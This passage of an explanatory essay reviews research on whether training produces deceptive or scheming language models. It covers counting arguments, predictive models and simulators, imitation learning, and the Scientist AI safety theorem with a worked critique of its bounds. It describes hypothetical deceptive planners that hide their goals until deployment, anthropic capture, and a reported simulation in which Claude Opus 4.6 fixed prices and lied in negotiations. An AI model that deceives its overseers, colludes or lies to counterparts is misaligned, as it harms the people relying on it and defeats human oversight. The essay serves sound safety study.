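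The lengths here are invented, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If the machinery for playing along took 4 bits instead of 12, the last comparison would favor deception by 16 to 1. Anyone making this kind of argument therefore needs to show how complex the intended goal is (predicting text may be a simple one) and how much extra machinery deception requires.

The argument also needs a reason to think that program length is the right measure for a neural network. A co-author of the essay objected in the comments that weighting by length makes a strong assumption about which models are likely, and that results about idealized computers may not carry over to networks. Redundancy in a network's weights does favour some simple functions, as described earlier, but nobody knows how to express that effect as a program length in bits. Hubinger would rather count the settings of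 a real network's weights, but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it.

### What a sound counting argument would look like

The dispute resumed in 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to its companion website, an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. The blogger Zack Davis, who also finds superintelligence terrifying, objected to this argument in a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay.

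Davis objected that counting works only if the possibilities are about equally likely. Your lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and each is equally likely to win. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong. Davis also noted that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels mostly worked, although an astronomical number of strange policies would have fitted those levels too. For Davis, the real question is whether the simplest behaviour that fits the data is the behaviour we want. Yudkowsky had already argued, in a list of reasons to expect disaster, that the two can differ.

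The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. For example, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", but a program that stopped after "is" would take its goal from whatever happened to be in the computer's memory, which could be any of many things besides helpfulness. This is the cancellation in the calculation above, where the 20 bits that specify a goal offset the number of goals. Byrnes concluded that a properly weighted count does not predict that networks fail to generalize, but can still predict bad goals.

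Byrnes also explained why CoinRun may be a poor guide. An agent that wanted to go right did badly when the coin moved, so training could correct it. A model capable of scheming would give the right answers whatever its goal was, so its answers in training would not count against any goal. Davis answered that the objection should have stated its assumption that training favours fast algorithms as well as short ones. Byrnes accepted that deception takes extra computation and that this counts against it, though perhaps very slightly. Byrnes also agreed that counting would be negligible evidence of doom if there were another reason to think that models won't scheme.

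Two disagreements remain. One is over how heavily training penalizes the extra reasoning, which is a question of measurement. The other is over whether to assume from the start that the model is a capable planner that could have been trained to pursue a different goal. Belrose and Pope reject this assumption. They think an AI learns many habits that suit particular contexts, and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. A planner that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one, so they expect training to favour something more specialized. This is a reasonable point about efficiency, but one commenter noted that some humans seem to have internal goals, and that humans scheme. Anyone arguing that AIs won't do the same has to identify a relevant difference between them and us.

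### Do separate training runs reach similar models?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if developers trained it twice. Researchers have tested this sort of claim on existing networks, with mixed results so far.

Davis cites two findings against chaos. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that continuous, low-loss paths through model space connect the networks that different training runs produce. Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training.

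Hubinger also points to "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exactly correct algorithm. This suggests that its early mistakes made little difference to the algorithm it ended up with. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who estimated how likely ordinary training was to find a given function and compared this with the chance of getting that function by drawing weights at random and keeping only networks that fit the data. The two probabilities were similar, so most of the bias toward particular functions seemed to come from how weights map to functions and not from the route that training took. But the probabilities were not identical, and even a small difference could matter for an outcome as rare as deception may be.

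On the other side, Hubinger cites *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which reports fine-tuning the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalized in the same way and others completely differently. Repeated runs of one reinforcement learning set-up can also range from success to learning almost nothing. Brown and Young's maze agents can't settle the matter, because with only one run per training sequence, it is unclear how much of the difference between agents was due to chance.

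The BERT result is the most relevant to safety because it concerns behaviour on new kinds of input. Low-loss paths are much weaker evidence about such behaviour. In the earlier example of x and x², every mixture (1 − t)x + tx² for t between 0 and 1 also fits the two training points. These mixtures form a continuous path from x to x² with no training error, but the output at x = 2 rises from 2 to 4 along it.

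Even perfect agreement between training runs would not imply safety, since in Hubinger's low-path-dependence case every run might produce the same deceptive model. Agreement would still let developers apply what they learned from studying one model to the next.

### A low estimate needs evidence too

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to expect schemers, but justifying such a low probability also requires a reason to expect models that don't scheme.

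There are two arguments that training is unlikely to produce a schemer. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. The other is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which seem badly suited to the long chains of reasoning that scheming involves. Both arguments concern the biases of real networks, but neither is strong enough to support a probability of scheming as low as 0.1%. A language model already has to respond very differently to two sentences that differ only by the word "not", and current reasoning models can write out long chains of thought instead of fitting them into a single pass through the network.

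Their broadest reason is that deep learning must be biased towards generalizing as people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. Another commenter attributes deep learning's success to developers, who have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize, and who collect more varied data and try again when it goes wrong. That works only for failures they can see, which would not include deception.

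The predictions by Hubinger and by Belrose and Pope both depend on how often a given training process produces each kind of model when several kinds fit the data equally well. Goldstein and colleagues could study this for ordinary generalization because they could identify networks that generalized badly by testing them on held-back examples with known answers. Nobody has an equivalent test for deceptive models, so nobody has measured the bias that either prediction depends on.

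## The case that predictive models are safer

Hubinger's argument that training favours deception depends on the intended goal being complicated. Predicting text may be a simple goal, so the same reasoning could favour honest models if developers train a model only to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this case and argues that such models are the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from AI. A user would give the model some text and have it predict what follows. The text might say that a researcher has started a project, and the model would predict what the researcher will have written a year later.

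They base their case on what the model might be doing internally, not on the training objective alone. If all we know about a model is that it learned to predict, they write, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution".

### Nine possible structures

Hubinger and colleagues list nine possibilities. They set four aside because they think a model that worked in any of these ways could not predict text well enough to match humans at other tasks:

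- **A loose collection of heuristics.** Predicting people who plan should require some ability to search for good options.
- **A model of which tokens tend to follow which.** What people write depends on events, so a good predictor has to represent the world as well as the text.
- **A simulator that picks one human at a time from a repertoire.** This fails for the same reason, since people respond to their surroundings and to each other.
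- **An agent pursuing a proxy such as correct grammar.** Real prediction earns a lower loss, so further training should remove the proxy.

They compare the other five by two features. The first is the "camera" the model tracks, meaning whatever turns the state of the world into the data relevant to the model. For a language model's training data, the camera includes everything from people writing on the internet to the software that collects, filters and tokenizes their text. The second is how the model gets from its prediction of the camera's data to an output.

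| Structure | Camera | How it produces an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimizing its loss | The contents of the training set, assuming that the model is in training | Chooses the output with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period, with their correct continuations | Chooses a policy for the whole period, which may include bad predictions now that make later ones easier |
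| Deceptive agent seeking power | Whatever its goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Chooses the output that leads to the best result for that goal |
| General inductor | Every process that could have generated its data, weighted by how well each fits | Combines the predictions from all of them |
| Predictive model of the world | A physical process, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | Gives the most likely next observation |

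Hubinger and colleagues hope for the last of these. A general inductor also only predicts, but it might conclude that its data come from a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could then influence the inductor's predictions, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture.

### Why a simple goal counts against deception

Any model needs a good understanding of the world to predict well, so Hubinger and colleagues compare goals by how much information each adds to that understanding. "Satisfy human preferences" adds a lot, because the model has to pick out human preferences from everything else it knows about, while "minimize the loss on the next token" adds almost nothing. A deceptive model can have a goal that doesn't require this extra information, but that gives it little advantage if the developers' goal is just as simple.

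A simple goal also makes deception less likely to arise by the path-dependent route, in which a model comes to understand its training while its own goals are still rough proxies for the intended one. If the intended goal is easy to learn, the model may have learned it by the time it understands its training.

The pretraining loss also scores immediate predictions, so it doesn't directly reward long-term planning. Knowing about its own situation does little to improve a model's predictions, and a model without that knowledge can't deceive its developers. This protection probably won't last, because knowing how developers filter their data or how other AI models work does improve predictions somewhat. Jacob Pfau suggested in a comment that the incentive to learn such things grows as developers clean their data more thoroughly. Hubinger agreed that the incentive exists, but thinks it is weaker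 than in reinforcement learning.

### Where the argument could fail

The camera may be harder to specify than the goal. A predictor needs a rule for cases that its training data don't settle, such as what to predict for a world with no humans left to collect text. Many rules fit the same data, and the simplest may be the general inductor's, which risks anthropic capture. A rule that restricts the model to physical cameras takes more information to specify. A deceptive model doesn't have to store any such rule, because it can work out which answer would serve its own goal.

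However, it needs a camera for that goal because it has to recognize success in any situation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the outcome depends mainly on which camera is simpler. The result could be sensitive to the camera's length. In the earlier comparison, which used invented lengths, an intended goal of 8 bits beat the deceptive models by 16 to 1. If the rule for the camera adds 10 bits, the predictor's weight falls from 2^−8 to 2^−18, while the deceptive models keep their combined weight of 2^−12 and win by 64 to 1. Nobody knows the real lengths, but developers could try to keep the intended camera simple by collecting data in a straightforward way.

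Another doubt is that later training might repurpose a predictive model's ability to plan, especially if that training includes reinforcement learning. People plan far ahead, so a model that predicts them well must be able to work through long-term plans. If developers reward helpful answers, the model might at first predict what a very helpful person would say. Training could then discard most of that prediction and keep only the person's planning process, which would choose the model's outputs directly.

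The hopeful alternative is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves the predictor intact and changes only what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. Developers might make it more likely to hold by mixing pretraining data into later training, or by penalizing the model for departing from the base model's probabilities.

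Many of the most useful predictions also concern things that never happen, such as the imaginary researcher's year of work, so nobody can check them against the truth. This would give a deceptive model a lot of freedom to mislead. Developers could mix in questions with known answers, but the model might recognize them, or answer deceptively despite the risk of being caught. A single deceptive answer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent deceptive models from arising than contain them. They expect prevention to be substantially easier with predictors than with other models, but they still want tools that can confirm a model isn't deceptive by examining its internal workings.

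### Simulators and their characters

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus set out a related view, known as "simulators", in which a base model is like the laws of physics and the characters in its text are like things that obey those laws. A character can have goals that the model does not have. A good predictor can produce characters with any goal, and it can predict their failure as readily as their success.

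This differs from thinking of the model as an agent that likes predicting text. Such an agent might steer towards text that is easier to predict, but pretraining doesn't reward this. Training can reward such steering when a model's outputs affect what it is judged on. For example, some image generators are trained to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. One of them, trained on anime pictures, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. It could avoid hands because its output determined which images the second network judged.

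Text predictors can affect their training data too, but over a longer period. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If that model can produce the same explanation, training reinforces the computation behind it. Training a model only to predict can therefore reward some effects on the world, even if none of the models has a goal.

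The simulators view also assumes that the model has learned to predict and has no goal of its own. *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* describes a hypothetical case in which training instead finds a program that simulates a demon called Azazel and outputs whatever Azazel chooses. Azazel wants paperclips, but predicts text accurately until people rely on the model for important decisions. Until then, the model would produce the same characters as a model with no goal of its own, so studying them would not reveal Azazel.

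Commenters questioned how likely this is. One argued that a program that simply predicts text should be simpler than one that simulates a genius who decides to predict text. Another gave a 75% chance that training GPT-like models without fine-tuning does not naturally lead to such agents. A third suggested that language models work roughly like a huge lookup table of shallow patterns. That would make Azazel unlikely, but it would also mean that a loose collection of heuristics can achieve more than Hubinger and colleagues expect.

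### Imitating humans

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans very probably wouldn't take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate well.

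The argument assumes that the imitation stays accurate on inputs unlike the training data, and it also depends on what humans would do in those situations. Nobody has ever had a realistic chance to control the whole world, so the fact that nobody has done it is weak evidence of what a person, or a perfect imitation of one, would do with the chance. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction is stronger, because far more people would want power than would want everyone dead. But their conclusion covers only extinction, and an imitator could do a great deal of harm without causing it.

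Most of the paper answers six arguments that an imitator might nevertheless cause extinction, and several of the answers address the doubts above.

On repurposed planning, Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a description of what those actions do. An imitator predicting someone who is setting up a computer factory might work out which emails that person would send. The plan has no effect unless something sends the emails. The routine could act on the world directly if its available actions were changes to the memory of the computer it runs on, but predicting a human never requires it to plan with those actions.

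They make two objections to deceptive alignment. The first is that a planner inside an imitator doesn't need to think of itself as part of a lasting world. Training selects it only for helping the network predict accurately, and it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the network before the computation ends. A model of its surroundings that covers only that computation is simpler than one that includes a lasting world, and explains the planner's experience equally well. Without beliefs about training and later use, the planner has no reason to deceive anyone.

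The second objection is that a deceptive planner would be useless during training. Some other part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and the planner only has to approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the planner with something that always approves, or change its weights to do something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this, because any other choice would make the predictions worse. Cohen and Hutter say this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the network's design. For example, the planner and the imitating part might share weights.

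They also doubt that a predictor would fall for anthropic capture. It might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings picked our world from a set of important, exploitable worlds and are broadcasting data from it. But the hypothesis that its data come from a world in that set is shorter, because it leaves out the beings, and it explains the data equally well. If the longer hypothesis were more plausible, we should believe it about our own experience too.

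These answers suggest that a deceptive imitator is an honest imitator with unnecessary parts added. That agrees with the argument from a simple prediction goal, but nobody has measured how strongly training removes such parts, which weakens both arguments.

The conclusion also applies only to imitators. Cohen and Hutter think that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a much greater risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a predictive base model. The paper shows that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain the agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor, which updates its probabilities by Bayes'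 rule, so a safe base model doesn't guarantee a safe assistant.

An imitator that can ask for help requires fewer assumptions about new situations. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that starts with no prior knowledge and can query the human it imitates. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. The queries quickly become rare, but the human has to remain available.

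### Are language models harmless only because they generalize weakly?

The AI researcher Leo Gao thinks language models have been benign because current neural networks generalize weakly, not because the models' objective is prediction. In Gao's view, language models would be dangerous too if they generalized better. As evidence, Gao notes that models trained with reinforcement learning are benign in the same ways, which would be surprising if the prediction objective were the main reason.

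The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal through reinforcement learning, but the worst it did was run past a coin. It had no model of the world outside the game, so it could not have interfered with the computer it was running on.

This comparison shows that a model can be harmless without a prediction objective, but not that the objective makes no difference. The objective might start to matter only when models generalize well enough to be dangerous.

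Either way, Gao is right that it is a mistake to simply assume that a language model that generalizes extremely well, perhaps to superhuman abilities, will keep the safety properties of current models. Gao sees this mistake in many simulators-style arguments, but thinks *Conditioning Predictive Models* seems to avoid it. Hubinger and colleagues consider only structures that could support human-level abilities, and they look for reasons why training would produce a safe one instead of relying on the good behaviour of weaker models.

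*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* makes a similar argument about the danger from systems that can quietly plot to bring about outcomes in the real world, as humans can. If language models are safe because they can't do this, their safety is little evidence about systems that can.

Better generalization could also make models safer, since good behaviour might carry over to more situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* cites machine learning's existing success on new kinds of input as a reason for some comfort. But the experiments on goal misgeneralization suggest that a model becomes more dangerous when its skills carry over further than its intended goal, while extra skill is much less worrying if the goal carries over equally well.

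*Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* proposes investigating this by checking whether alignment training has different effects on models that probably generalize better, for instance because they trained on code or written reasoning. Much of this work would be difficult outside the leading companies, which keep the details of their post-training secret.

If Gao is right, predictors and agents should both become more dangerous as they generalize better. If the danger comes from the training objective instead, it should appear mainly in models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Models in 2026 are far more capable than those of a few years ago, and they aren't always benign. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, assigned to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations.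 This behavior fits both explanations, because developers have increased models' abilities and the amount of reinforcement learning at the same time.

Comparing a model with its own base model helps to separate the two, since both went through the same pretraining. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered two tasks and said a coin flip would choose between them. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it gave substantially more probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The base model typically gave each side about 50%, the right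 forecast for a fair coin.

Post-training had therefore distorted a prediction towards a preferred outcome, which is some evidence that the objective matters. The distortion is harmless here, and most people would share the preference. The result also doesn't show whether a base model would stay harmless if it generalized much better.

Other observations suggest that much of the predictor remains after post-training. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. They also found that thinking of an assistant as a simulated character remained as useful in 2025 as before, even though developers greatly increased post-training that year. But they think even more post-training could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character. This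 is possible in principle, because networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess through reinforcement learning alone.

None of this shows whether Gao's explanation is right. A better test would be to track base models as they become more capable and compare them with reinforcement learning agents that generalize equally well.

### A harmless predictor can still help to build an agent

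Even a perfect predictor might give dangerous answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* gives the example of asking a non-agentic AI how to cure cancer. The AI's answer could include building an agent to find the cure. If someone followed those steps, the agent could be as dangerous as any other.

The usual reply is that this risk comes from how people use the predictor. The predictor doesn't choose its answer to create the agent, and the answer has no effect until someone acts on it. A chemistry textbook can be dangerous in the same way. Developers can restrict access and check answers, and these measures are more reliable when the model isn't trying to get around them.

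Careful users can still cause harm by accident. Suppose someone uses a predictor to forecast what cameras will show after each of many possible actions, and always takes the action with the most happy people on camera. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could select an action that only makes people look happy. This could happen even if every forecast is accurate, because the user's search supplies the goal and the cameras don't show everything the user cares about. Scaffolding that carries out a predictor's suggestions can create the same problem without a person making each choice.

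A request for a paper far beyond current human research may lead the model to predict that an AI probably wrote it. An accurate predictor would then write what that AI would write, even if the AI were malicious. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a major danger and suggest wording requests so that the model predicts what a human would write.

The reply that these are risks of use doesn't cover risks that might arise inside the model. To make a difficult prediction, a predictor might search for an algorithm that solves the problem, then run one that has its own goal. An agent with good goals would try to avoid this because it could cause harm, but a pure predictor would have no such reason. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models to check their own searches. Developers could also have models do more of their reasoning in written steps, so that no single pass through the network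 is powerful enough to search for a whole algorithm.

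## The Scientist AI safety theorem and its unproved premises

The arguments so far have been informal comparisons of which kind of model has the simpler goal or fewer unnecessary parts. Bengio and colleagues instead prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Their theorem concerns Scientist AI, which LawZero is still developing. The limit depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

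Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a network could acquire a goal during training, even though training begins with random weights, which are very unlikely to encode a coherent goal, and aims at an idealized scientist that only wants to understand the world. The theorem addresses this possibility.

### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero plans to use much the same text as companies that train language models, but to label every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. "The Earth is flat" would become something like "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. Many such records would teach the model about people who believe in a flat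 Earth without teaching it that the Earth is flat.

The model must also explain why people made the recorded claims, and its candidate explanations for a claim X must include "X is true", with a probability. Users can then ask how likely X is, instead of what a person would say about it. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. Suppose one theory starts with a probability of 80% and a rival with 20%, but the rival makes the data ten times as likely. Multiplying each starting probability by the relative likelihood of the data gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the rival's probability rises to 2/2.8, or about 71%. If the first theory gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow and the rival gives 60%, the posterior chance of rain is about 46%. Scientist AI would have to weigh an enormous number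 of theories, with higher starting probabilities for shorter ones, so its network can only approximate the posterior. The training loss is zero if the network matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, though those answers can still be wrong.

Scientist AI's training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that nothing in it may reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Training that scored a model on events its own predictions had influenced could reward it for making those predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then plays badly for Brazil to make sure of it. The requirement rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes,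 as well as subtler feedback such as keeping whichever version of the model proved most accurate in use.

The predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers. During training, it estimates what would happen if the system released a given answer, treating that answer as imposed from outside. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating these hypothetical cases accurately an open problem.

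Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Roughly, if two sets of possible futures are equally likely under the prior and differ only in how chance events turn out, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the predictor's published forecast sets the odds, so a forecast of 70% for "right" makes "right" 70% likely. A predictor steering the counter to +5 would favour "right" at both +3 and −3. An invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images, so if it favours "right" at −3 it must favour "left" at +3. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection has a gap even in this simple case. Bengio and colleagues also say the property is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

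The last part is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The software converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, the software returns "noprediction" instead.

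In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.8, and a cautious guardrail would withhold the answer.

### The theorem and its proof

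The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Unlike α, which applies to single answers, A_safe applies to the whole period of use. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm to get past it.

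The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands and uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialization, when the weights are random.
- **C_bad** limits how far training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If one in a million of a band's predictors is dangerous at initialization and C_bad is 100, at most one in 10,000 is dangerous at any later step.

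Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step t of training:

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof takes three lines, where B stands for a band and P_0 for probability at initialization:

1. P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) × P_t(B), summing over all bands, because every predictor is in exactly one band.
2. In each band, P_t(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad × P_0(dangerous | B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.
3. So P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell, because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

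For example, suppose that 20% of training runs are in a band where one predictor in a million was dangerous at initialization, and 80% are in a band where one in ten million was. If C_bad is 100, the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to one in 10,000. Averaging the two bands' limits, weighted by their share of runs, gives a tighter limit of about one in 36,000.

The proof is correct, but it would also hold for a training process that always produced dangerous predictors. If one in a million predictors is dangerous at first, a C_bad of a million is always large enough, because training can't raise the fraction above 1. The limit on the probability is then 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. The theorem supports safety only if the product of C_bad and the initial fraction is small, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that it is.

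### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, uses Go to explain why agents should be rare among random networks. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, a player moving at random makes a good enough move every turn with probability 0.01^100 = 10^−200. Bengio concludes that agents with difficult goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

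Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful messages to each, so the guardrail would have to wrongly pass 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make them all is 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. They present this calculation as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

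The paper's Appendix B replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a predictor's errors as a point in a high-dimensional space and, in the simplest case, assumes that the predictors in a band are spread evenly over a sphere centred on the posterior. A predictor counts as dangerous if a large share of its squared error lies in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. With 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter, the average share is 1%. If danger requires a share of at least 50%, the appendix's formula gives an upper bound of e^−807, or about 10^−350, on the fraction of predictors that are dangerous.

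That formula is wrong, although the theorem does not depend on it and correcting it makes little practical difference. The formula is exp(−(d/2) × D(v‖m/d)), where d = 1,000, m = 10, v = 0.5 and D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It gives about 10^−350, which can't be an upper limit because the exact probability is about 10^−141, the same as the chance of at most four heads in 499 tosses of a fair coin. The two arguments of D are in the wrong order, and swapping them gives e^−319, or about 10^−138.

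For less tidy cases, the appendix gives a bound with four terms:

P_t(dangerous | B) ≤ exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − S)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S | How rare one harmful pattern of errors would be if predictors were spread neutrally over the band |
| ln N | How many different patterns of errors would cause the harm |
| K_init | How far real random initialization favours these patterns over a neutral spread |
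| K_train | How far training favours them, through anything it responds to, such as gradients or curvature |

Suppose S is 319, as in the corrected example, and the other three terms are 30, 20 and 50. The exponent is then −219, and the limit is about 10^−95. But if K_train were 270 instead of 50, the exponent would be positive and the limit would exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that K_train depends on the number of separate errors the harm requires, which should be far smaller than the number of questions a predictor can answer.

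### What happens when errors share a cause

The chatbot calculation assumes that the 10,000 mistakes are independent. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it can't coordinate its answers through notes, but they all come from the same weights. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in a band have learned to treat making a lonely person more dependent on a chatbot as harmless. Each of them might pass all 10,000 messages for that reason. The chance of all 10,000 mistakes would then be 1%, the same as the chance of any particular one.

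The probability of all the mistakes occurring together depends on the number of independent causes, not the number of mistakes. If each cause has a probability of 1%, three independent causes give a probability of one in a million, and 100 give 10^−200. Even if only one predictor in a billion had the mistaken belief about dependence, that probability would be 10^19,991 times the figure for independent mistakes. Such shared causes are plausible, because in experiments on emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples made models behave badly on many unrelated questions.

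Appendix B allows for this by counting only the "effective number" of independent errors, but that number could be one. Bengio and colleagues also argue that broad errors tend to put a predictor in a different loss band. This helps if training then moves the predictor to a better band by correcting the shared belief, but the change of band doesn't reduce R_shell, the largest dangerous fraction in any band, including high-loss bands. The four-term bound handles this better because it lets developers weight each band by how often training is in it.

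A similar problem arises in flat directions, where a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. Suppose an error in one of the 10 harmful dimensions raises the loss only 1% as much as an equally large error elsewhere. Predictors with the same loss can then have errors ten times as large in those dimensions. The chance that at least half of the squared error lies there rises from 10^−141 to about 45%.

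Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions could ruin the bound in this way. As one safeguard, they require training to give "non-negligible weight" to questions about harm. This should increase the penalty for errors on those questions, but they do not work out how much weight would be enough.

### Accurate predictors are rare too

Good predictors are also extremely rare among random networks. If a random network had a one in ten chance of coming close to the posterior on any one question, its chance of doing so on 1,000 unrelated questions would be 10^−1,000. By the reasoning in the Go example, training should never find an accurate predictor. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a counting argument that fails in the same way, because it wrongly implies that networks never generalize.

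The theorem avoids this absurd result by comparing predictors only with others in the same loss band. Training can move from common, inaccurate predictors to rare, accurate ones, and the theorem concerns the fraction of those accurate predictors that are dangerous.

That fraction can be large even if dangerous predictors are extremely rare overall. Suppose that only 10^−200 of random networks are dangerous and only 10^−1,000 of random networks are as accurate as a fully trained model. Every accurate network could still be dangerous, because accurate networks are far rarer than dangerous ones. So the Go calculation, which is about random play in general, doesn't limit the dangerous fraction in the band where training ends.

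In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck. "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" he asked. This is reassuring about typical random networks, which encode no knowledge, but a random network that happened to be in a low-loss band would already encode a great deal about people and what harms them. Bengio and colleagues recognize that they need the stronger claim that dangerous predictors remain rare at every level of loss.

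Nobody can check that claim by sampling random networks, because at odds like 10^−1,000 an accurate one would never turn up. In the bands that matter most, the dangerous fraction at initialization is a ratio of two probabilities, both far too small to measure directly.

### Whether training could favour danger

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) gives an early version in two steps. If training takes no account of the effects that predictions have on the world, agents have no advantage over other predictors. If the target of training is also not an agent, agents are at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only with a signal that it is getting closer.

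Training can find such rare solutions when there is a signal to guide it. Some networks have learned to play Go at superhuman strength from random weights, an outcome that training raised from odds like 10^−200 to near certainty. Their training rewarded winning, whereas Scientist AI's training would never reward harm. This difference is the strongest part of the argument.

However, training can favour a harmful property without rewarding harm. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to go right although it was rewarded only for reaching the coin. Suppose that one in a million predictors in some band is dangerous, but that one in 100 of those with a general-purpose planning routine is. If training nearly always produces such a routine because it helps to predict people, the dangerous fraction rises about 10,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations can occur,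 but expect them to be weak because nothing in training identifies which predictors are dangerous.

Mingard and colleagues found that training and random sampling produce a given function with similar probabilities, which suggests that training does not usually make a function much more probable. But the rarer a set of predictors is, the more training could multiply its probability. A set that starts with a probability of 10^−141 would have to become 10^139 times more probable to reach 1%, and Mingard and colleagues' comparison can't rule this out because it only covers functions that turn up often enough to count.

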